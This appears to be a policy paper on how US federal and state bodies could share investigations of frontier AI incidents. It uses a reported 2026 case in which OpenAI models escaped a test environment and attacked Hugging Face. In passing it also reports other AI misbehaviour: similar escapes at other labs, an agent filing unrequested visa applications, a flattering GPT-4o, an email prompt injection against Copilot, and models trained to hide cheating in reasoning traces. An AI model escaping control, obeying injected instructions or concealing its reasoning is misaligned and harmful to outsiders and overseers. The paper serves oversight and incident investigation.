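Under a place-of-harm rule, the victim's state leads the investigation. Hugging Face has offices in New York and Paris, and its servers may be in neither city. OpenAI also found that its models had used accounts on four other services during the attack, so four more places could have a claim. New York would have the best claim among the states, but its investigators would be across the country from the engineers who could explain the models.

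Under a place-of-harm rule, related incidents would also go to different offices. OpenAI filed a separate incident report with the Commission about the German wiki where its agents had posted messages, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Germany would investigate the wiki incident and New York would investigate the attack on Hugging Face, even if the same fault in training caused both.

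States can reduce this problem by choosing one state to act for the rest. Harvey (2026), in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, reported that New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in June on behalf of a coalition of 42 states. The subpoena covered records on matters such as advertising and how the company keeps users engaged. Choosing a lead state for an urgent technical case would be harder, because the states would have only days to agree.

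A home-state rule assigns the case to the state where the developer is based, roughly as Europe's data-protection law does among its member countries. The investigators are close to the staff and records, and a local court can enforce their demands. But on July 16 nobody outside OpenAI could have identified it as the developer, and OpenAI didn't know either. The rule would have left the case without a lead investigator for at least the first four days, when evidence is easiest to lose.

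After that, California would have led the investigation. It would also lead investigations involving Anthropic, Google and Meta, so the rule would make California nearly a national investigator, even though it seems to spread cases among the states.

"Home" is ambiguous too, since a company can have its headquarters in California, incorporate in Delaware and train its models in Texas. In *A Federalist Approach to AI Policy*, Hodges and Cochrane (2025) of the Heritage Foundation treat this choice as an advantage. They propose that states and the federal government offer charters that AI companies could join voluntarily. If xAI chartered its Grok model in Texas, California couldn't impose conflicting rules on the issues the charter covered. Federal minimum protections would stop states from competing to be the most lenient. That might work for written rules, but if the charter also decided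 who investigated incidents, a developer could choose its investigator. Federal minimums can require an investigating office to have staff and legal powers, but they can't easily ensure that it questions developers rigorously.

### Dividing by type of risk or by secrecy

Frazier (2025), a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, told a House subcommittee that developing frontier models is a national matter, while states may regulate how people use AI locally. If investigations were divided the same way, the central regulator would investigate the Hugging Face attack, because it began in an internal test.

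But one of the models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. Europeans have also struggled to decide whether the incident belongs to development or use. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably falls outside the AI Act's reporting regime because the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market. DIGITAL SME, which represents small European technology companies, stresses that GPT-5.6 Sol is a released product whose provider must secure it and report serious incidents. An official won't be able to settle this kind of question on the first day if lawyers still can't agree months later.

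Sorting cases by subject is no more stable. If one office handled cyberattacks and another handled misalignment, the Hugging Face case would have moved from one office to the other when OpenAI revised its account of the cause, just as the investigators were beginning to understand it.

The central regulator needs some rule on classified information, because a state investigator without a clearance can't read a secret file. Nothing in the companies' public accounts suggests that the attack involved classified material, so a certified body could have led the investigation. But the federal government decides what to classify, so an agency could reserve a whole case for the central regulator by classifying a single log, even if the case concerned the agency's own contract with the developer. It would be better to reserve only the classified evidence. Federal staff with clearances could examine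 it and give the certified body an unclassified summary. If most of the case is classified, the central regulator should lead.

The table shows who would have led under each rule if California and New York had both had certified bodies.

| Dividing line | On July 16, with the developer unknown | On July 21, after OpenAI's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Severity, by damage | A certified body, but the rule doesn't settle which | The same |
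| Severity, by danger revealed | Unclear | Central regulator |
| Place of harm | Probably New York | Probably New York, with possible claims from elsewhere |
| Developer's home state | Nobody | California |
| Development or use | Unclear | Central regulator, unless the released model counts as use |
| Classified information | A certified body, but the rule doesn't settle which | The same |

A usable law needs at least one rule for deciding whether a case is federal or state, and at least one for deciding which state gets it. Severity, type of risk and secrecy can be used only for the first decision, and location only for the second.

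### The case against leaving incidents to states

Frazier argues that a developer can't afford fifty training runs to suit fifty legislatures, so one state's rules on training affect everyone, including people who never voted for that state's legislators. This is a strong argument against state training rules but a much weaker one against delegated investigations. An investigator who asks why a model misbehaved doesn't change how the company must train the next one, and under delegation Congress would have approved the state's role. Frazier also considers threats such as AI-assisted biological weapons plainly national, which is a good reason for the central regulator to keep incidents that involve such weapons.

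Arnold and Llerena expect the federal government to lead on national security because states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy. Some members of Congress seem to assume the same. A bipartisan bill that cited the Hugging Face attack would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Certification can partly address the concern about expertise by rejecting weak offices, but it can't create more experts, and any expert California hires is unavailable to the federal office. This supports the earlier suggestion to certify only three or four states.

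The small number of developers is another reason to doubt delegation. The NRC shares its work with states partly because radioactive materials have thousands of users, while a single federal team could get to know every frontier developer in the country. But incidents can increase without any new companies if existing developers test and use their models more. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's disclosure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

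Cross-border harm, which Fiebig saw as a reason for an international body, is a clearer reason for the central regulator to keep a case. A state can ask a foreign government such as Germany's for evidence, but a national government has established channels for such requests and more to offer in return.

A state might also go easy on companies that pay many of its taxes and salaries. The history of SB 1047, California's stricter predecessor to SB 53, gives some reason to worry. In 2024, eight of the state's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom calling the concerns behind the bill hypothetical, and Newsom vetoed it. Mission Local reports that the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, now regards those concerns as vindicated, and that his campaign for Congress has benefited from hundreds of thousands of dollars in support from Anthropic and OpenAI employees.

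The later record is more reassuring, since California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) described Bonta building an AI accountability programme months before the attack. Still, KQED links OpenAI's for-profit restructuring to an agreement with Bonta's office, so the office has its own past decisions to defend. A federal regulator can also feel pressure to protect companies it sees as national champions. Pairing the home state with investigators from a state that has no large AI developer would be more useful than assuming either level of government is immune to such pressures.

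### The case for leaving incidents to states

A central office with two teams could finish eight cases a year if each investigation took three months. If developers reported 20 incidents worth investigating, 12 would wait or get no investigation. Nobody knows the real number of such incidents yet, so this example justifies only a way to pass cases on when a queue forms, which is how the NTSB uses the FAA, and not a large state programme.

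States could also check a company's account of an incident. DIGITAL SME complained that almost everything the public knew about the attack came from the company responsible. METR and Redwood later added an outside account, but they agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. According to Mission Local, they could examine a period of 18 days, longer than the week Senator Blumenthal's office had cited. That period still excluded irregular activity that OpenAI had detected in May.

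A federal investigator with legal powers could remove those limits without a state's help. The argument for a second public office is therefore strongest when the federal regulator's own decisions are in question. In ordinary cases, a second office may mostly add another round of interviews.

Supporters of state action give more weight to the consequences of federal inaction. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, argued that states have to protect their consumers while leaving room for innovation. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general from both parties urged Congress not to preempt state laws on AI risks, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). OpenAI now makes a related argument, which it calls reverse federalism. As Goryachev explains it, AI safety regulation has to rely on state law because no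 federal AI safety statute exists.

Representative Ro Khanna, who signed the 2024 letter and doesn't regret it, prefers a federal AI safety institute. That would be a better answer if the institute existed and were willing to investigate. But delegation doesn't automatically help when the central regulator is unwilling, because a certified body that must wait for a federal assignment could wait indefinitely. Marshall could act in August only because Alabama's subpoena rested on the state's own consumer law. To keep investigations going, the statute would have to require the central regulator to hand a case to a certified body if it doesn't claim the case by a deadline.

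### Reserved cases and a default lead

The law could start by giving temporary responsibility to whichever certified body first hears of an incident. That body would secure the evidence and tell the central regulator within a day, even if it didn't yet know the cause or which developer was involved.

The centre would then have seven days from the identification of the developer to claim the case, and could do so only if it fell on a published list of reserved cases:

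- suspected theft of model weights by a foreign government
- a model's substantial help towards weapons capable of mass killing
- a model that escapes its developer's control and attacks outsiders
- a case in which most of the important evidence is classified

If the central regulator did not claim a case, the certified body in the developer's home state would lead the investigation jointly with one from a state that has no large AI developer. If the home state had no certified body, the other state's body would lead alone. Developers with no home state in the US would also need an assigned lead, which the central regulator could choose by rotation.

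In July 2026, a New York body could have begun preserving evidence as soon as Hugging Face told it about the attack. Once OpenAI identified its models on July 20, the central regulator would have had until July 27 to decide whether to take the case. It should have taken it, since the models had attacked outsiders and the evidence was spread across several countries. California's investigators could have handled interviews and records in San Francisco while federal staff determined the cause, following the NTSB's model. If the central regulator had approved OpenAI's safety plan, it should have let someone else determine the cause.

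States would keep smaller incidents, such as a safeguard that failed in testing or a customer's misuse that caused limited harm. Anthropic's case, in which a model accidentally submitted visa applications to a government website, would be harder to assign because it affected an outsider but was hardly an attack. A certified body should get that case, because the harm was slight and the body's staff would learn a good deal from the evidence about how models come to act outside a test.

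## How the central regulator takes back a case or a programme

A certified body's investigation may stall because its lead investigator resigns or the developer refuses to hand over training records. The central regulator can take over that investigation without changing the body's certificate. If the problem extends beyond one case, the regulator can suspend or withdraw the certificate, which affects all the body's cases. The older US programmes have detailed rules for taking back a whole programme but only scattered rules for taking back a case. An AI regulator would probably need to take back cases more often than whole programmes.

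### Taking over one investigation

OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, has a modest version of this power. When it handed enforcement back to North Carolina in 1995, it kept the right to step in if an employer turned state inspectors away and the state couldn't get a warrant, or if the state was temporarily unable to enforce the law properly (OSHA, *North Carolina State Plan; Suspension of Limited Concurrent Federal Enforcement*, 1995). Federal inspectors could then deal with a single workplace without declaring that the whole state programme had failed.

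The NRC, which oversees state nuclear materials programmes, has an emergency power that looks similar. After notifying the governor, it can suspend all or part of a state's agreement without a hearing if a danger needs immediate action and the state hasn't dealt with it in a reasonable time. But under an internal NRC procedure, *Emergency Suspension of Section 274b. Agreement* (2021), staff shouldn't treat a single or isolated event as grounds for suspension. That caution makes sense when a state could lose its whole programme. An AI regulator would need a separate power to take over single cases, because one escaped model could be an emergency on its own.

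The grounds for a takeover should be easy to check. They could include a missed deadline for securing evidence, a developer's refusal to cooperate that the certified body can't overcome, a conflict of interest, or new facts that put the case on the reserved list. The central regulator shouldn't be able to take a case because it dislikes where the investigation is heading. If the regulator's own decisions are in question, any takeover should send the case to someone else.

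A hearing before the takeover would often come too late to save the logs. The takeover should therefore start as soon as the central regulator gives written reasons. The certified body should then be able to challenge it before a neutral official within, say, ten days.

While the central regulator takes over, the developer must still obey the demands it has already received. When Idaho gave up its nuclear materials programme in 1991, *Reassertion of Regulatory Authority in the State of Idaho* (Denton, 1991) proposed an order keeping the state's licences and outstanding orders in force as if the NRC had issued them. An AI law should do the same for demands to preserve evidence. Otherwise, a developer could argue that it was free to delete its logs once the office that had asked for them was no longer in charge.

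The certified body should hand over everything it has collected, along with a list of what it requested and never received. Interview transcripts need more care, because an engineer may have spoken freely knowing that state law kept the transcript from officials who seek penalties. If the transcript goes to a federal agency that also imposes fines, the same protection must still apply. A few of the state's investigators should move with the case, because they will remember doubts that nobody wrote down.

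Once the central regulator has removed the obstacle, for instance after a federal court has ordered the developer to produce its records, it should return the case to the certified body. If the regulator keeps the case to the end, the certified body should be free to publish any disagreement with the findings.

### How OSHA takes back a state programme

OSHA's options depend on how far a state has got through the approval process. While a state plan has only initial approval, OSHA can quickly end its agreement to hold back federal enforcement.

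OSHA must revoke a state plan's final approval before it can enforce the law alongside the state again. It publishes its reasons, gives the public 35 days to comment, and must offer an informal hearing if it receives substantial objections. After revocation, the state keeps its programme and the two governments agree on who covers what. OSHA later either restores final approval or moves to end the plan, according to OSHA's *Arizona State Plan for Occupational Safety and Health; Proposed Reconsideration and Revocation* (2022).

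OSHA ends a state plan altogether by withdrawing its approval. The grounds in OSHA's *Procedures for Withdrawal of Approval of State Plans* (1975) include consistently weak enforcement and too few qualified staff. Anyone with an interest can petition OSHA to start withdrawal proceedings. Before starting them, OSHA must give the state 45 days to explain why it shouldn't. If OSHA goes ahead, the state gets at least another 30 days to respond, and the case goes before an administrative law judge. The burden of proof is on the Labor Department, whereas in the pipeline programme it is on the state.

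A state that loses approval for its plan also loses its federal grant, but it may keep cases it has already begun if they are unrelated to the reasons for withdrawal. Under the regulation, a case begins when the state issues a citation. Safety investigations never lead to a citation, so an AI law should treat a case as begun on the day the certified body opens it. Whether the body keeps the case should then depend on whether it can safely finish it. A body that loses its certificate for late paperwork could probably complete its current investigations, while one that loses it for leaking evidence should hand over every file at once.

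### How the NRC does it

The NRC has more intermediate steps. It first puts a weak state programme under closer oversight, which in its stronger form requires a written improvement plan and a call with the NRC every two months. The next step is probation, which needs the commission's approval and normally lasts a year or less. The NRC's *Placing an Agreement State Program on Probation* (2017) requires the state's plan to identify the root causes of its problems and name a person responsible for each product the state promises. The state keeps all its powers during probation, but the NRC makes its failings public by informing the governor, Congress, the press and every licence holder in the state.

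If that doesn't work, the NRC can suspend the agreement and do the state's regulatory work itself. The state can first ask for a hearing, either before the commission or before a board of three: the chair of the states' organisation, an NRC lawyer and a senior NRC official from another region. The two NRC members outnumber the states' representative, and the commission can overturn the board's decision. After suspension, the state transfers its licence files or gives the NRC access to them, according to the NRC's *Suspension of a Section 274b. Agreement* (2011). The NRC can lift the suspension once the state has fixed its problems.

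An emergency suspension takes effect without a hearing and lasts only as long as the danger. The state must give the NRC a list of its licence holders, the radioactive material they have and the places they use it. If it can't, the NRC uses its own national databases to find the riskiest sources. An AI regulator would need a similar backup, such as a central register of each open investigation and where its evidence is stored. When the emergency ends, NRC staff go through the unfinished work with the state and can let the state complete enforcement cases that the NRC has started.

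Termination is the last step, and a state that later wants its programme back must apply for a new agreement. The NRC can terminate an agreement without first putting the programme on probation.

The table shows how both agencies have used the stronger measures.

| Programme | Measure | Effect on the state | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace safety | Resuming enforcement under an initially approved plan | Federal officials work alongside the state | North Carolina, 1991–1995 |
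| Workplace safety | Revoking final approval | Federal authority returns alongside the state's | Proposed twice for Arizona, dropped both times |
| Workplace safety | Withdrawing approval of the plan | The plan and its federal grant end | Threatened in North Carolina in 1992 |
| Nuclear materials | Probation | The state keeps its powers but must follow an improvement plan | Georgia from 2013 and Mississippi from 2022 |
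| Nuclear materials | Suspension | The NRC takes over all or part of the work for a time | No known case against a state's wishes |
| Nuclear materials | Termination | The NRC takes the work back | Idaho in 1991, at the governor's request |

Probation has been available since 1997, but Georgia was the first state to receive it (NRC, 2013). Mississippi was the second, and it came off probation after about 15 months (NRC, 2023). Both states had made significant progress by then but stayed under closer oversight. Two cases aren't enough to tell whether the NRC rarely uses probation because states respond to milder pressure or because it is reluctant to.

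### North Carolina after the Hamlet fire

On September 3, 1991, a fire at the Imperial Food Products chicken plant in Hamlet, North Carolina, killed 25 workers and injured 56. Locked exit doors caused some of the deaths, and nobody had ever inspected the 11-year-old plant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Taking Over Enforcement of N. Carolina Worker Safety Laws*.

Eight days later the AFL-CIO, the main US federation of trade unions, petitioned OSHA to withdraw approval of the state's plan. According to OSHA's *Notice of Petition to Withdraw Approval of North Carolina State Plan* (1991), the federation alleged that the state had never met the staffing targets set in 1985, which were 50 safety inspectors and 27 health inspectors.

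On October 24, about seven weeks after the fire, OSHA ended its agreement with the state and began handling complaints of unsafe conditions that reached federal officials, calls referred from the governor's safety hotline, and complaints from workers who said their employers had punished them for raising safety concerns. North Carolina had asked for the help and kept running its own programme. In March 1992, again at the state's request, OSHA also took on the state's backlog of uninvestigated complaints. It was the first time in its 21-year history that OSHA had taken over part of a state's enforcement.

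OSHA could move this fast because North Carolina still had only initial approval, 18 years after receiving it. If the state had held final approval, OSHA would have had to go through notice and comment first, unless the state voluntarily gave up that status. A long provisional period leaves a state's status unsettled, but it also makes federal intervention easier.

OSHA separately pressed the state to reform. In January 1992 it reported serious deficiencies and gave the state 90 days to correct them. In April it found the state's answer inadequate and gave the state 45 more days to show why OSHA shouldn't withdraw approval of its plan. In June the state made promises that OSHA found satisfactory. The state then changed its law, increased funding and increased its enforcement posts to 115, 104 of which it had filled by February 1995.

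OSHA returned authority to the state in stages. The state resumed handling retaliation complaints in July 1992, after creating and training a dedicated unit. OSHA was ready to hand back the rest by mid-1994 but delayed until March 1995 over two new concerns. One was that a state ergonomics programme might let participating employers avoid inspections. An AI regulator should set the conditions for returning authority when it steps in, so that new issues don't keep prolonging the intervention.

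Hamlet shows that a threat to end a programme can be credible after a disaster, when the public is watching and the state wants help. But if the AFL-CIO was right about the staffing targets, the risk of losing its plan hadn't persuaded North Carolina to meet them in the six years before the fire. The improvement also faded. The state won final approval in 1996, but by 2011 its inspections had fallen to about 4,500 a year, the fewest since 2001, according to Claims Journal's *20 Years After North Carolina Plant Fire, Inspections Declining* (2011).

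### Arizona and the threat of revocation

Arizona had held final approval since 1985, so OSHA had to use the slower procedure. The first dispute began in 2012, when the state passed a law requiring fall protection for workers building homes only from 15 feet, while the federal rule required it from 6 feet. After two years of talks, OSHA proposed in August 2014 to revoke final approval.

OSHA later credited those proceedings with bringing Arizona into line, but rejecting the state's weaker rule probably did more than threatening the whole programme. In April 2014, four months before OSHA published its proposal, the governor signed a law that would repeal the rule if OSHA formally rejected it. OSHA rejected it in February 2015, and the state went back to the federal rule. OSHA did not drop the proposed revocation until 2019, as its *Arizona State Plan for Occupational Safety and Health* (2019)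 recounts.

In April 2022 OSHA proposed revocation again, with a longer list of complaints. Arizona's penalties had been too low for more than six years, and it had missed deadlines for adopting several federal standards and inspection programmes. It had also failed to adopt an emergency standard protecting healthcare workers from COVID-19, which states had to adopt within 30 days. OSHA chose revocation over ending the plan because it thought the state could still fix the problems.

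On July 5, Arizona told OSHA that it had adopted the overdue rules and passed two laws, one tying its penalties to the federal ones and another making it easier to adopt emergency standards. OSHA postponed the hearing planned for August and invited more comments. In February 2023 it withdrew the proposal, according to OSHA's *Arizona State Plan for Occupational Safety and Health; Proposed Reconsideration and Revocation* (2023).

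This is fairly good evidence that the threat worked, because Arizona fixed within months problems that had persisted through six years of critical annual reports. But a state could solve most of those problems by changing its laws and rules. A certified AI body that kept misreading training logs couldn't fix that the same way, and a threat might drive away the people it most needed to keep.

The process was also too slow for the emergency that had helped prompt it. When OSHA withdrew the proposal, almost 19 months after Arizona missed the deadline for the healthcare standard, the state had adopted only the standard's record-keeping requirements. Arizona kept full control of its programme throughout. An AI regulator with only this procedure would have to leave every urgent case with a body it no longer trusted, so it needs a separate power to take over cases.

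### A fallback needs its own investigators

Idaho's programme shows how smoothly a takeover can go if the central regulator has people who already do the work. Two of the state's radiation specialists resigned in 1987 and another left in 1990, leaving only one. By early 1991, 50 to 60 inspections were overdue. The legislature wouldn't fund the programme properly, and the state calculated that it would have to charge licence holders an average of about $1,175, more than twice the NRC's average fee.

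Governor Cecil Andrus gave the programme back on March 25, 1991, while arguing that a properly funded state office would have done the job better. The NRC took over on April 26. Denton estimated that the NRC would need only one or two more full-time technical staff to oversee about 130 licence holders, with some extra effort at first.

The NRC absorbed Idaho's programme easily because it was still regulating these materials directly in 21 other states. It now does so in only ten. That doesn't prove it would struggle today, but each new agreement adds a programme it might have to take back and leaves its own staff with one less state in which to do this work. Its suspension procedure requires officials to assess the cost of taking over a programme before they recommend suspension, which is sensible but could also make them hesitate.

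OSHA initially added four investigators in North Carolina, while the reformed state programme needed 115 enforcement posts. The comparison is rough because OSHA was handling only some complaints, but four investigators could help a struggling state programme and could not have replaced it.

An AI regulator could lose its skills faster. Suppose it has eight investigators, a fifth of whom leave each year, and certified bodies take every case for five years. Only two or three of the eight would remain, and the replacements for the others would never have led a real investigation. If the regulator then took over a difficult case, it would be moving the evidence from a struggling team to an inexperienced one. Certified bodies would have little reason to fear losing a case, because they would know the regulator couldn't finish it.

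### ARI's permanent government share

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI policy advocacy group, tried to prevent this problem in its August 2026 blueprint for federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. The blueprint concerns private verifiers, not state investigators, who examine developers' safety practices. The government would at first conduct every examination itself, because no healthy market of verifiers exists yet.

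Later, a government examiner and an accredited private verifier chosen by the developer would both examine each area of risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. In the final phase, two private verifiers could do most of this work, one chosen by the developer and the other assigned by the government. Work in an area of risk would move to private verifiers only after the regulator had certified, against fixed criteria, that the area had enough accredited capacity.

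The government would always keep a share of the examinations in every area. ARI gives three reasons: its examiners would keep up with the technology, they could reproduce a verifier's work, and their results could be compared with those of private verifiers. The government would also always decide for itself whether a developer's safety framework was good enough. ARI's earlier article, *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, argued that the government must be able to act whenever private verifiers fail.

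The argument about skill applies equally to states, because federal investigators get out of practice whether the work goes to a company or to a state such as California. ARI also expects the government to run short of time before expertise, which resembles the argument for giving cases to states when there is a backlog.

ARI's safeguards against commercial pressure are less relevant to state bodies, which don't depend on developers' fees. These safeguards include routing the fees through a government fund and limiting how much of a verifier's income can come from one company. A state body may still favour a large local employer. Unlike a verifier, a state that loses its certificate may keep investigating under its own law and compete with the federal team for the same evidence.

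Certifying capacity by area of risk would be harder for incidents than for planned examinations, because an incident can change category partway through, as the Hugging Face attack did. It would be better to require general competence from every certified body and let it borrow specialists.

The size of the government's share also matters more for incidents than for regular examinations. ARI doesn't set a figure. Even a small share of regular examinations might keep a federal team busy, but if only eight serious incidents occur in a year, a tenth of them is less than one. The central regulator could lead at least two investigations a year, or a quarter of the total if that is more, even when none of the incidents is on the reserved list. In a year with too few incidents, it could run staged ones to reach the minimum. The states would gain less experience this way, but they could send people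 to work on the federal cases.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Stopping a dangerous model requires a different power from taking over an investigation. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

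A provisional order would need only a preliminary finding and would expire after 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would require a full written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

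ARI's blueprint has a shorter emergency order, which would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have to challenge the order. ARI's version gives better protection against a mistaken or political order, but government lawyers would have only three days to assemble evidence about a model they might barely understand.

An emergency order wouldn't settle who investigates. If a certified body were leading an inquiry, the Secretary could restrict the model while the body kept the case. The central regulator could also take over an inquiry into a model that was no longer dangerous. With separate powers, officials wouldn't have to declare a catastrophe just to replace a slow investigator. The Hugging Face attack might not have justified an emergency order, since the bill sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk.

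The two processes would still affect each other. The Secretary must lift an order once the developer meets its conditions or the risk has passed, and the investigators may be best able to judge whether either has happened. A provisional order followed immediately by a final one would last 135 days in total, but a difficult investigation could take longer. The bill requires private verifiers to alert the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and certified bodies should have the same duty.

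An order that stopped all internal use of a model could prevent investigators from running it again to find out why it misbehaved. Each order should therefore require the developer to preserve the model and allow investigators to test it in a sealed environment.

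## The technical capacity an investigator needs

Testing a preserved model in a sealed environment takes computing power, secure premises and people who understand how such models work. This testing comes late in an investigation, and by then much depends on what someone saved in the first hours.

### Saving the record

AI systems can leave little evidence behind. At a federal workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, James Perry of the security firm CrowdStrike described AI infrastructure as short-lived and often unlogged. Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity, also a security firm, argued that forensic work fails unless someone recorded beforehand the conditions needed to reproduce the event. Both abstracts appear in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026). The two firms sell help with this problem, but they are probably right, because a legal demand cannot recover logs that nobody kept.

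Companies may delete the logs an investigator needs, or never store them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also have agreements with some customers to store nothing by default.

A 30-day limit on keeping logs can leave little time to preserve evidence. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models first tried to escape their test environment around July 9, 2026. If OpenAI had applied such a limit to its own tests, the earliest logs would have expired on August 8, five days after state attorneys general told the company to preserve evidence.

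Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep complete logs for an initial period. They want the logs kept longer when investigators need them or when an agent does riskier work, such as spending a user's money. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by acting on other systems.) They also distinguish what developers should include in an incident report from what they should keep in case an investigator asks for it.

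| Evidence | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted extracts that bear on the incident | Everything that went into and came out of the model and the software around it, with times and identifiers |
| The system | Exact model and system version, and settings that aren't sensitive | Training records, a log of changes for each version, and the means to run the system again |
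| Tools the agent used | Each tool's name and version, and what it let the agent do | Each action the agent tried, what came back, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

Investigators can easily overlook the exact version of the system, which is hard to reconstruct later because a developer may update the model or the surrounding software several times during an investigation. On the first day, they should record a hash of the model's files, which is a short code computed from the files that almost certainly changes if anyone alters them. Months later, they can use the hash to check that they are testing the same model.

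People containing an incident can accidentally destroy evidence. Stopping an agent halfway through a task may erase its working memory, so responders should copy that memory first if they can do so safely. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) calls for a plan, written before each system's release, for what to do with the system while investigators look for the cause of an incident. It also recommends instructions for reproducing incidents and for recording who has handled the affected systems and data.

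### Sorting the possible causes

Once investigators have a timeline, they need theories to test. Aviation investigators trace an accident's chain of causes from the airline's organisation to the pilot's mistake. Ezell and colleagues adapt this method to AI agents and look for causes in the system, its context and the agent's errors.

System factors are choices the developer made before the incident. They include the training data, the feedback that shaped the model's behaviour, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (the software that passes information to the model and carries out its actions).

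Contextual factors are specific to the job the agent was doing. The user may have given it an unclear task, or it may have had access to more tools than it needed. It may also have read a web page containing hidden instructions, an attack known as prompt injection.

Ezell and colleagues call the agent's own mistakes cognitive errors. An agent can miss information, misunderstand it, choose a bad course of action, or carry out a good one badly. The term describes the agent's observable behaviour and doesn't assume that the model has a humanlike mind. These errors come immediately before the harm, but the system and the context produce them. An investigator who stops at "the agent misunderstood its instructions" has therefore identified only the immediate cause.

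A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, shows how much an outsider can learn without the developer's records. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public information that the scaffolding had failed to filter the email, but not whether the model had failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or had recognised them and obeyed anyway. The two failures would probably need different fixes.

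The model's reasoning trace, the text in which it works through a task before acting, might settle such a question. It is among the most useful kinds of evidence because it can point to causes in the system, the context or the agent's errors. But Ezell and colleagues cite research showing that a trace doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer, and that penalising a model for writing about cheating can teach it to hide the cheating. Before trusting a trace, investigators should ask whether the developer trained the model on the content of its traces.

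Even the developer may not know what caused an incident. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, it found that the model had become far too flattering. The company suspected a combination of several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. An investigator who tests each change alone could therefore miss the cause, but even three changes make eight possible combinations to test.

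### Why a rerun may not repeat the event

Logs can show what happened, but Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) describes how hard it is to determine a cause from observable behaviour. Running the model again lets investigators change one suspected cause and see whether the behaviour changes, but the model may behave differently the second time even if they change nothing.

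Part of the reason is chance, since a language model usually picks each word at random from a weighted list. Developers can often repeat the same random choices by reusing a number called a seed, which is why Ezell and colleagues want seeds in incident reports. Even with the same seed, the output may differ, because processors sometimes add numbers in a different order when they are handling other work. This changes the rounding very slightly, which may lead the model to pick a different word, and everything after that word can change too.

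By the time of the rerun, a website may also have changed its pages, or a company may have repaired the flaw that the agent exploited. Investigators can't attack the original victim again, so they have to build a copy of its systems. The record of each tool's state is very important because the model may behave differently if the copy is a poor one.

A rerun that doesn't reproduce the misbehaviour is weak evidence that the model won't misbehave again. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 100 on average, investigators who run it 100 times still have a 37% chance of seeing nothing wrong. They need 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, and about 3,000 if it occurs once in 1,000 runs.

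Finding the cause takes even more runs, because investigators have to compare rates. If the behaviour appeared in 20 of 1,000 runs with the original system prompt and in five of 1,000 with a corrected one, that would be good evidence that the prompt contributed. With only 100 runs of each, investigators would expect about two cases compared with one or none, and chance could easily produce that difference.

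All this can use a lot of computing power. The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, so 299 complete reruns of something similar would take almost 900 days of running time, although many could run at once. Investigators can instead restart the model from a point shortly before the decision that matters, with everything it had seen up to then. They can do this hundreds of times with the computing power needed for a few complete reruns, but only if the developer kept a full record of that moment.

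If investigators suspect that a training run contributed to the incident, they need the copies of the model that the developer saved before and after that run. Comparing these copies is affordable, whereas training a frontier model again without that run would cost far more than any state investigator could pay. A law on evidence should therefore require developers to keep these copies, and the version involved in the incident, for a set period.

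### Safe access and independence

Investigators may need more than the customer interface. Ezell and colleagues suggest that a severe incident could justify "white-box" access, which lets investigators examine the model's internal workings, or more limited "grey-box" access. The developer could provide this access on its own premises or through a special connection with technical support.

Moving the model to a government laboratory would give investigators more control, but it would create a second place from which someone could steal the weights. In most cases, the better choice is a room at the developer's premises with machines cut off from the internet. A model that has already escaped one test environment needs stronger isolation than that environment provided, and someone outside the developer should check the isolation. A state office that can't arrange both shouldn't rerun the model.

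Investigators will find it harder to stay independent when they work on the developer's premises. They will need company engineers to explain the system, but they should choose the tests, enter the commands and keep their own copy of every result. They should also draw their own samples from the full logs, because a company that selects the extracts can influence the finding even if it says nothing false.

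Investigators are harder to find than a room for them to work in. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, writes that the federal government lacks the model access, the methods and the developers' talent that a frontier evaluation needs. The government has classified intelligence and secure computers, but Khan says the clearances and data-sharing arrangements for using them in this work don't exist in usable form. Clearances can take months, so a certified body should have two or three investigators cleared before it needs them.

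### What CAISI can do now

CAISI is the closest the United States has to a federal team for investigating frontier AI incidents. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its main job was still to test models and develop standards.

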